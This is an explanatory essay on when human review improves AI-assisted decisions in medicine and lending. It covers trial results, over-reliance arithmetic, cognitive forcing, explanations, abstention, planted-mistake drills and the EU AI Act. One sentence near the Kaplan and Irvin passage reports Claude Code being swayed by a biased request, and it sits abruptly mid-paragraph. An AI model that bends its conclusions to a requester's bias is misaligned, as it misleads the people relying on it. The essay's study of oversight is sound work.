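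The AI in those experiments is also old. Later medical trials used LLMs, and the table includes *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). The two results from 2025 come from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*.

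| Task and year | Model | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh, 2024) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing treatment and next steps (2025) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases (2025) | PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis (Everett, 2026) | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Kidney disease (Bentegeac, 2026) | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

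The AI working alone scored highest every time, but its lead over the doctors who used it was tiny in the second row and not statistically significant in the fourth. Much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

In the kidney trial, doctors answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected themselves in only 85 of 178 cases. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the share of doctors misled when the advice was bad could be higher than one in 69. In the trial in Pakistan, errors planted in an LLM's advice did lower doctors' scores.

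The doctors who were about to get AI help got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who never got help. The gap could be chance, or the first group may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues conclude from studies like these that in the thinking parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They expect human supervision to make the AI perform worse. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they blame algorithm aversion and loss of skill, and compare medicine with chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. One of the four researchers invests in OpenAI,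 and another runs an AI healthcare company. The head of the American Medical Association told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that doctors have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them.

That reply is about what patients want, but the argument is about what would treat them best. A better objection is that most of the evidence comes from written cases, in which somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. In at least one more realistic test, which used 76 real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 gave the right or nearly right diagnosis 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors, though o1 still worked from text that other people had written.

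People can improve on the answers of a more accurate AI, provided they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined answers from doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models. Nobody has to decide whether to believe the AI, because the answers are combined after everyone has given one.

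### How much caution is too much?

A person who reviews the AI's advice has to accept enough of the right advice and catch enough of the wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases. When people set its advice aside, they work out their own answer, which may turn out to be the same as the AI's. That answer is right 80% of the time if the AI was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. If *a* is the share of right advice people accept and *w* is the share of wrong advice they accept, then

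accuracy = 0.9 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.8] + 0.1 × (1 − *w*) × 0.6

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | – | – | 78% |
| AI alone | – | – | 90% |
| Trusting reviewers | 95% | 80% | 90.3% |
| Discerning reviewers | 95% | 30% | 93.3% |
| Suspicious reviewers | 60% | 30% | 87% |

The trusting reviewers' accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.903, slightly higher than the AI's, even though they follow four out of five wrong outputs. The suspicious reviewers resist wrong advice as well as the discerning ones do, but they reject so much right advice that the hospital would do better without them.

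In this example, accuracy falls by 0.18 percentage points for each one-point drop in acceptance of right advice, but rises by only 0.06 points for each one-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice. Caution therefore improves accuracy only if acceptance of wrong advice falls by more than three times as many points as acceptance of right advice. When researchers report only that over-reliance fell in an experiment, we can't tell whether decisions improved.

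As the AI gets better, reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override. If the AI were right 98% of the time and nothing else changed, even the discerning reviewers would be right only 97.9% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone.

### When to defer, check or collaborate

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who pointed out that colleagues can mislead doctors too, propose four zones to help doctors decide when to defer to an AI, check it or collaborate with it. The arithmetic suggests two questions that any such decision should take into account. Who is more accurate alone on this kind of case, and can the person tell when the AI is wrong? Those questions give a grid of their own:

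| | Person can often tell when the AI is wrong | Person can rarely tell |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more accurate | Check its output, and override it for a specific reason | Defer in single cases, and test the AI regularly on many |
| Person is more accurate | Collaborate, using the AI to find what the person missed | Let the person decide, since the AI's advice may do harm |

Bird photographs belong at the bottom left and hotel reviews at the top right. Deferring to an algorithm doesn't mean trusting its supplier. If a hospital's doctors can't spot a bad output by looking at it, the hospital has to compare many outputs with what later happened to the patients.

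Leaving ethics and law aside, Steyvers and Kumar ask in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024) why a person should be involved if always following the AI gives the best results. In the top right of the grid, accuracy alone gives little reason to involve one. But a single task can fall into several parts of the grid. A model might be better than doctors at diagnosing most patients but worse with those whose symptoms are unusual. According to *Medical Economics*, a few recent studies found that doctors matched or beat AI on such cases. A hospital that knows only the model's overall accuracy can't tell for which patients it should defer to the model.

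### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy gives a missed cold the same weight as a missed heart attack. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI makes 50 mistakes, ten of them severe, and doctors make 100, one of them severe. The AI is right 95% of the time and the doctors 90%. If a severe mistake is as bad as 50 minor ones, the AI's mistakes are as bad as 40 + 10 × 50 = 540 minor ones and the doctors' as bad as 99 + 50 = 149, so the AI does more than three times as much harm despite being more accurate.

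Real models can make such mistakes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a test of 31 LLMs on real requests for specialist advice, in which their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Models' scores on tests of medical knowledge only moderately predicted their safety. But doctors make severe mistakes too, and Everett and colleagues found that AI help made very low scores less common. A hospital needs to count severe mistakes by doctors, by the AI and by the two together before choosing who makes the final decision.

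Accuracy figures also describe past performance. Suppose the AI in the earlier example falls from 90% to 70% accuracy because the hospital has changed its laboratory equipment. Anyone who always follows it is now right 70% of the time, while the discerning reviewers are right 81.9% of the time. These reviewers are slightly less accurate than an excellent AI but much more accurate than one that has broken down, provided they can recognise its new mistakes, which may look nothing like the old ones.

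A person may also have information that the model lacks. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that doctors who depart from an AI's advice aren't necessarily making an error if they have information the AI lacks. But most of the experts in Grove and Meehl's studies had extra information too, and it seldom helped them predict better than the formula. The broken leg justifies overriding the formula because it is a definite fact with an obvious effect on the outcome. People who also override the formula because of impressions such as an applicant's weak handshake will do so far too often.

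Finally, people may be entitled to reasons as well as a correct decision. The Austrian who was refused a phone contract had a right to an intelligible explanation whether or not the credit check was accurate. According to Huang and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk medical AI to make outputs interpretable and disclose how well their systems perform. Without reasons, a patient can't point out that the record lists the wrong medicine, and a doctor can't notice that the model has missed a broken leg.

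Giving reasons can reduce accuracy, though. More than three quarters of the Danish physicians thought it was important to see the dipstick result separately from the AI's output, and seeing it led them to count the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues suggest that a tool could combine several tests into one result without showing them individually. That would prevent the double counting, but it would leave the doctor with less to say to a patient who asks why she isn't getting antibiotics.

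## Which practices keep human judgement engaged?

Combining several test results into one only requires changing what the screen shows. Researchers have tried many other changes to screens and working routines. Most involve a trade-off, because people who become warier of wrong outputs often become warier of correct ones too.

### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors used such steps long before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main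 source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more right suggestions. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy when the AI was right was 72% without a forcing step and 67% with one. This trade-off is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

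Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised their share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

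Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing steps made automation bias worse.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, found that people's final answers were about equally accurate whether they first answered before or after seeing an AI's suggestion, even though answering first should prevent anchoring on it. Using photographs of skin, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases. Some participants answered and then saw the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered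 without it. The finding held for both the public and physicians.

Xu and colleagues still recommend answering first, because seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. Among those who saw the AI first, the share of fully deferential participants was about eight percentage points higher for the public, though this could be chance, and 19 points higher for physicians who got explanations from an LLM. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was, and the AI was usually wrong in two or three cases. Someone who didn't know the answers could meet that definition while ignoring the AI.

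Answering first can also make people cling to their own answers. In the kidney trial, doctors who had committed to a wrong diagnosis switched to GPT-5's correct one less than half the time. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions helped doctors only if they came before the doctors had formed their own hypotheses.

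A better reason to record people's first answers is that, without them, a hospital can't calculate how often its doctors abandon a right answer for a wrong output, or keep a wrong answer despite a right output. It also can't tell whether their unaided skills are declining. The hospital could get this information by recording first answers for a random sample of patients, which would take much less time than recording them for every patient.

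### When do explanations help?

Showing people the reasons for an output should let them reject it when it is wrong, unless wrong outputs come with reasons that sound as good as those for correct ones.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose medicines for 15 written cases. GPT-4o's advice was right about 73% of the time, and some students also saw its reasoning. The explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. On average, the gain was

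0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

If those two effects stayed the same size, explanations would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 44% of the time. But the average conceals harm to some students. Among competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Like all the students, they had recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice, but this didn't protect them.

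Xu and colleagues compared bare suggestions with fluent explanations of the same AI's outputs. The table shows how much each changed the public's accuracy.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Suggestion explained by an LLM | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

This is fairly direct evidence that fluent wording increases over-reliance, at least among people without medical training. The LLM rarely invented a feature of the mole, but more often treated an unclear one, such as a slightly uneven edge, as a sign of cancer.

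Wrong suggestions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whether or not an explanation came with them. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. That may be true, but without AI the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

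The format of an explanation may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult published cases. Some radiologists worked without AI, while others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points |
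| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the steps helped radiologists find mistakes, but GPT-4 also made fewer mistakes when it had to reason step by step. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the steps had no significant advantage. The advantage remained under a different statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy, so it is unclear whether seeing the steps itself helped. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, whether they saw the steps or only the answer. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time, perhaps because a long list seems complete.

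Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations reduce over-reliance in some experiments and not in others because people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. In five studies, 731 participants tried to solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Simpler explanations and larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance.

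An explanation makes checking easier when it points people to something they can verify faster than they could do the whole task. A loan officer who is told that an applicant missed payments in March and April can check two entries in a file, but one who is told that the applicant's "overall profile suggests elevated risk" has to assess the application from scratch or accept the output. Even a true reason may not justify the conclusion, so the officer still has to decide whether two missed payments matter that much.

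*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that even cognitive forcing usually leaves people reacting to the machine's recommendation. It proposes helping people test their own hypotheses instead. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask the system for the evidence for and against it, without learning which diagnosis the system ranks first. This might prevent anchoring, but the AI would be less helpful to a doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis.

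### Do warnings make people more careful?

Many designers show a confidence level so that people will check doubtful outputs. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, some students saw a single recommendation and others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. The students may have thought a persuasive explanation resolved the uncertainty shown by the probabilities. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a warning that the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

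A stronger warning worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The study's 72 physicians, all trained in AI, assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

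The traffic light reminded physicians to pay attention and in effect gave them second opinions, because it was based on the average rating of three other LLMs. That is useful, but we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the extra information, the reminder or the benchmark figure. The other LLMs are also likely to miss the same mistake if the patient's record omits an important symptom.

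The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases, which makes a warning look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If a red light appeared for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, about 89% of the red lights in these cases would mark wrong recommendations.

| Recommendations | Wrong ones with a red light | Right ones with a red light | Red lights that are correct |
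|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 500 are wrong | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 1,000, of which 50 are wrong | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In the second row, doctors would soon learn that most red lights are false alarms and might start ignoring them. A hospital therefore needs to test a warning at the error rate its doctors will see in practice, and count how often the warning leads them to reject good advice.

### Does responsibility make people check?

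A loan officer who expects more blame for wrongly overriding an algorithm than for wrongly following it has a reason to follow it. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether changing who is responsible changes how physicians use AI. Each of 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise their own.

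| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| No special arrangement | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Physician and AI developers equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompts triggered by disagreement | 71.7% |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect, which should worry organisations whose main safeguard is a policy that makes the human user accountable. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance. The prompts at the moment of disagreement clearly helped.

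It is less clear why they helped. Physicians in that group revised their answers more often than those with no special arrangement, so they may have improved by accepting more right advice. The published results don't report separately on the cases where GPT-5.2 was wrong. But physicians in the equal-responsibility group also revised more often and did not become more accurate. Each group had only 24 physicians, and no patient, lawsuit or promotion depended on their answers.

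Prompts that appear when the physician and the AI disagree cannot flag a case where both make the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that people may stop noticing the prompts after a while. Still, the prompts add little work, and they direct attention to the cases where at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

### Letting the system pass on hard cases

Some systems abstain, meaning that they give no output when they are unsure and pass the case to a person. Let *c* be the system's probability of being right, *h* the person's chance of being wrong, *L* the cost of a mistake and *t* the cost of the person's time. It is worth passing the case on when

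(1 − *c*) × *L* > *h* × *L* + *t*.

If a mistake costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and the reviewer is wrong in 10% of the cases the system hands over, each handover costs £120 on average. The system should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 88%, since its own mistakes would cost more than that on average. If the reviewer is wrong in 30% of these cases, the threshold falls to 68%, because consulting someone who struggles with hard cases is less useful.

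In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to use a model's answer and when to defer to a clinician. On past records from British breast screening, it would have reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Such records can't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC referred to them. The Swedish mammography trial tested a related but more cautious approach, in which the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read an image.

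People's judgement also depends on what they see when they receive a case. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people sorting wildlife photographs did better when they knew that the AI had passed the photograph to them but didn't see its guess. This makes sense, because even a guess that the system classes as unreliable can anchor people's judgement.

Abstention fails when a system is confidently wrong. If new laboratory equipment makes every reading too low, the hypothetical infection model may score ill patients as safe and pass none of them to a doctor. A hospital should therefore also send a random sample of confident outputs for review. Abstention can also raise overall accuracy while making results worse for a minority group, so the hospital should compare each group's results before and after introducing it.

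A system could also always give its answer but only sometimes explain it. Khanna and colleagues calculate that always showing explanations achieves 52% of the greatest possible benefit in their setting, while showing them only when the AI is especially confident would achieve 70%. They didn't test the second policy on students, who might learn to treat a missing explanation as a warning.

### Planted mistakes and records of overrides

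Airports have long checked whether screeners are paying attention by using software to insert a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software reveals the picture after the screener makes a decision. These added pictures measure performance and make weapons less rare. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. As AI systems improve, their mistakes become rarer, which may also make them harder to notice.

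*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes a similar test for AI advice, in which an organisation would deliberately insert mistakes into outputs and see whether staff caught them. There is much less evidence for this practice in hospitals and banks than in airports. A hospital would also have to make sure that nobody treated a patient on the basis of a planted mistake. It could use closed cases, or have software reveal the mistake before an order goes through.

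Catching a few planted mistakes, like a system's short record of success, is weak evidence of reliability. Someone who misses 45% of mistakes still has a one in twenty chance of catching five in a row. After 30 catches in a row, it would be reasonable to think that the person misses fewer than 10%, since someone who misses 10% would have only about a 4% chance of doing that (0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04). This applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. If the tests are all misprinted numbers, passing them is weak evidence that someone would notice a model predicting the wrong thing.

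Override records take less work to collect, because staff produce them as they work. A low override rate may mean that the outputs are excellent or that nobody is checking them. Suppose staff override five of 500 outputs, and an independent review of a random sample suggests that about 50 of the 500 were wrong. In that case, staff caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. Without the review, the bank might have taken the five overrides as evidence that its model was 99% accurate.

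The bank should also track the results of overrides, though it can do this only when an officer approves a loan against the model's advice. Ranking officers by these results would therefore test only their judgement in approving loans, not in refusing them. The records are useful for the effective challenge that bank supervisors ask for, provided someone can change the model when the overrides reveal a fault.

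### Writing down the question

All these practices help people judge whether an output is right, but they do little good if the model was built to predict the wrong thing. Before a hospital or bank starts using a model, it should write down what the target stands for, which action the output will inform and what result would show the model is unsuitable. Three earlier failures show what such a statement could have contained.

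| System | What the target stood for | Action it informed | Result that would show a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost prediction | Need for care | Offering extra help | Patients with equal scores are not equally ill |
| Pneumonia risk | Danger if treated at home | Sending patients home | A dangerous illness appears to lower risk |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Sepsis doctors hadn't yet noticed | Starting treatment earlier | Scores predict poorly before doctors respond |

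These tests look obvious in hindsight, but someone who hadn't thought of differences in access to care might not have compared Black and White patients with the same score. The exercise does at least make a team state that it is using cost as a proxy for need, which gives a nurse or patient a specific assumption to dispute.

No trial has shown that writing such statements improves decisions made with algorithms, but medical research offers indirect evidence that committing to a test in advance matters. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers generally had to register their main outcome in advance. Treatments and methods had also changed, so registration may not explain all of the drop. Claude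 Code was most easily swayed by a biased request when its plan had no rule for what would count as support. A hospital that has already paid for a model has a similar reason to find that it works.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a bank rejects applicants whose risk of default is above 10%, and asks a loan officer to review applications close to that line. It could combine these practices as follows:

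1. Before using the model, the bank writes down that the score estimates the chance of default among people it lends to, that officers will use it to approve or refuse loans, and that it will withdraw the model if borrowers scored below 10% default at a rate above 15%.
2. The bank tests the model, the officers and the two together on past loans. If officers rarely improve on the model, they stop reviewing single applications and spend the time on step 6.
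3. An officer reads an application and records a risk of 6% before seeing the score.
4. The screen shows a score of 13% and the facts that raised it most, two missed payments, with a link to each entry.
5. The officer and the model are on opposite sides of the line, so the screen asks the officer to check those facts. The payments turn out to belong to someone else with the same name. The officer corrects the file, and the new score is 7%.
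6. Each month, the bank inserts mistakes into some closed cases, and compares overrides and a random sample of accepted outputs with what later happened.

If the missed payments had been real, the officer's original estimate would not have justified overriding the score. A wrong name on a file is like the professor's broken leg, a definite fact that the formula didn't have. The bank should ask for a short reason whether the officer accepts or rejects the score, so that accepting it isn't less work than rejecting it.

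The evidence for these steps is uneven. Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments support the checkable facts in step 4, and Liu and Wu's trial supports the prompt in step 5, although neither involved loans. Step 3 is mainly for measuring the officers, and the airport evidence for step 6 is indirect. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. If 60 of every 1,000 applications fall near the line and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews would take ten hours of staff time per 1,000 applications, plus time for the monthly checks.

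### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

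These duties were to begin in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in eight listed areas, including hiring and credit scoring, and left the oversight duties unchanged. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes only bought time.

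Being aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it, since Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after a warning or training. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier note that Article 14 makes suppliers responsible for enabling awareness, although much of the bias depends on how an organisation uses the system. For example, a supplier that puts a warning in the manual doesn't control whether a loan officer has time to act on it.

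### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
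3. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems that would otherwise seem too flawed.
4. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to catch it takes the blame instead of the agency or supplier.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that its form of oversight works, and the public could review this before the agency could go ahead.

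Some evidence counts against the second step. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A fault had made their software show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the callers and could look up records, so they had information that didn't depend on the faulty score. In many experiments, by contrast, people have only the algorithm's output and a short written case.

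Laux replies differently, arguing that institutions can improve oversight, for instance by treating overseers as fallible and having others check their work. Other defenders say that oversight isn't only about accuracy, because people who are refused should be able to put their case to someone who can change the decision. That is a good reason to offer appeals, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a reviewer will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

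Green's third step is harder to answer. WISeR's rules require a clinician to review every denial the AI recommends, which makes the pilot sound safer even if the clinicians never disagree with the AI. Under Article 14, a regulator could answer much of Green's objection by asking for results as well as procedures, such as how many planted mistakes the overseers caught, how many correct outputs they rejected, and whether they did better than the system alone.
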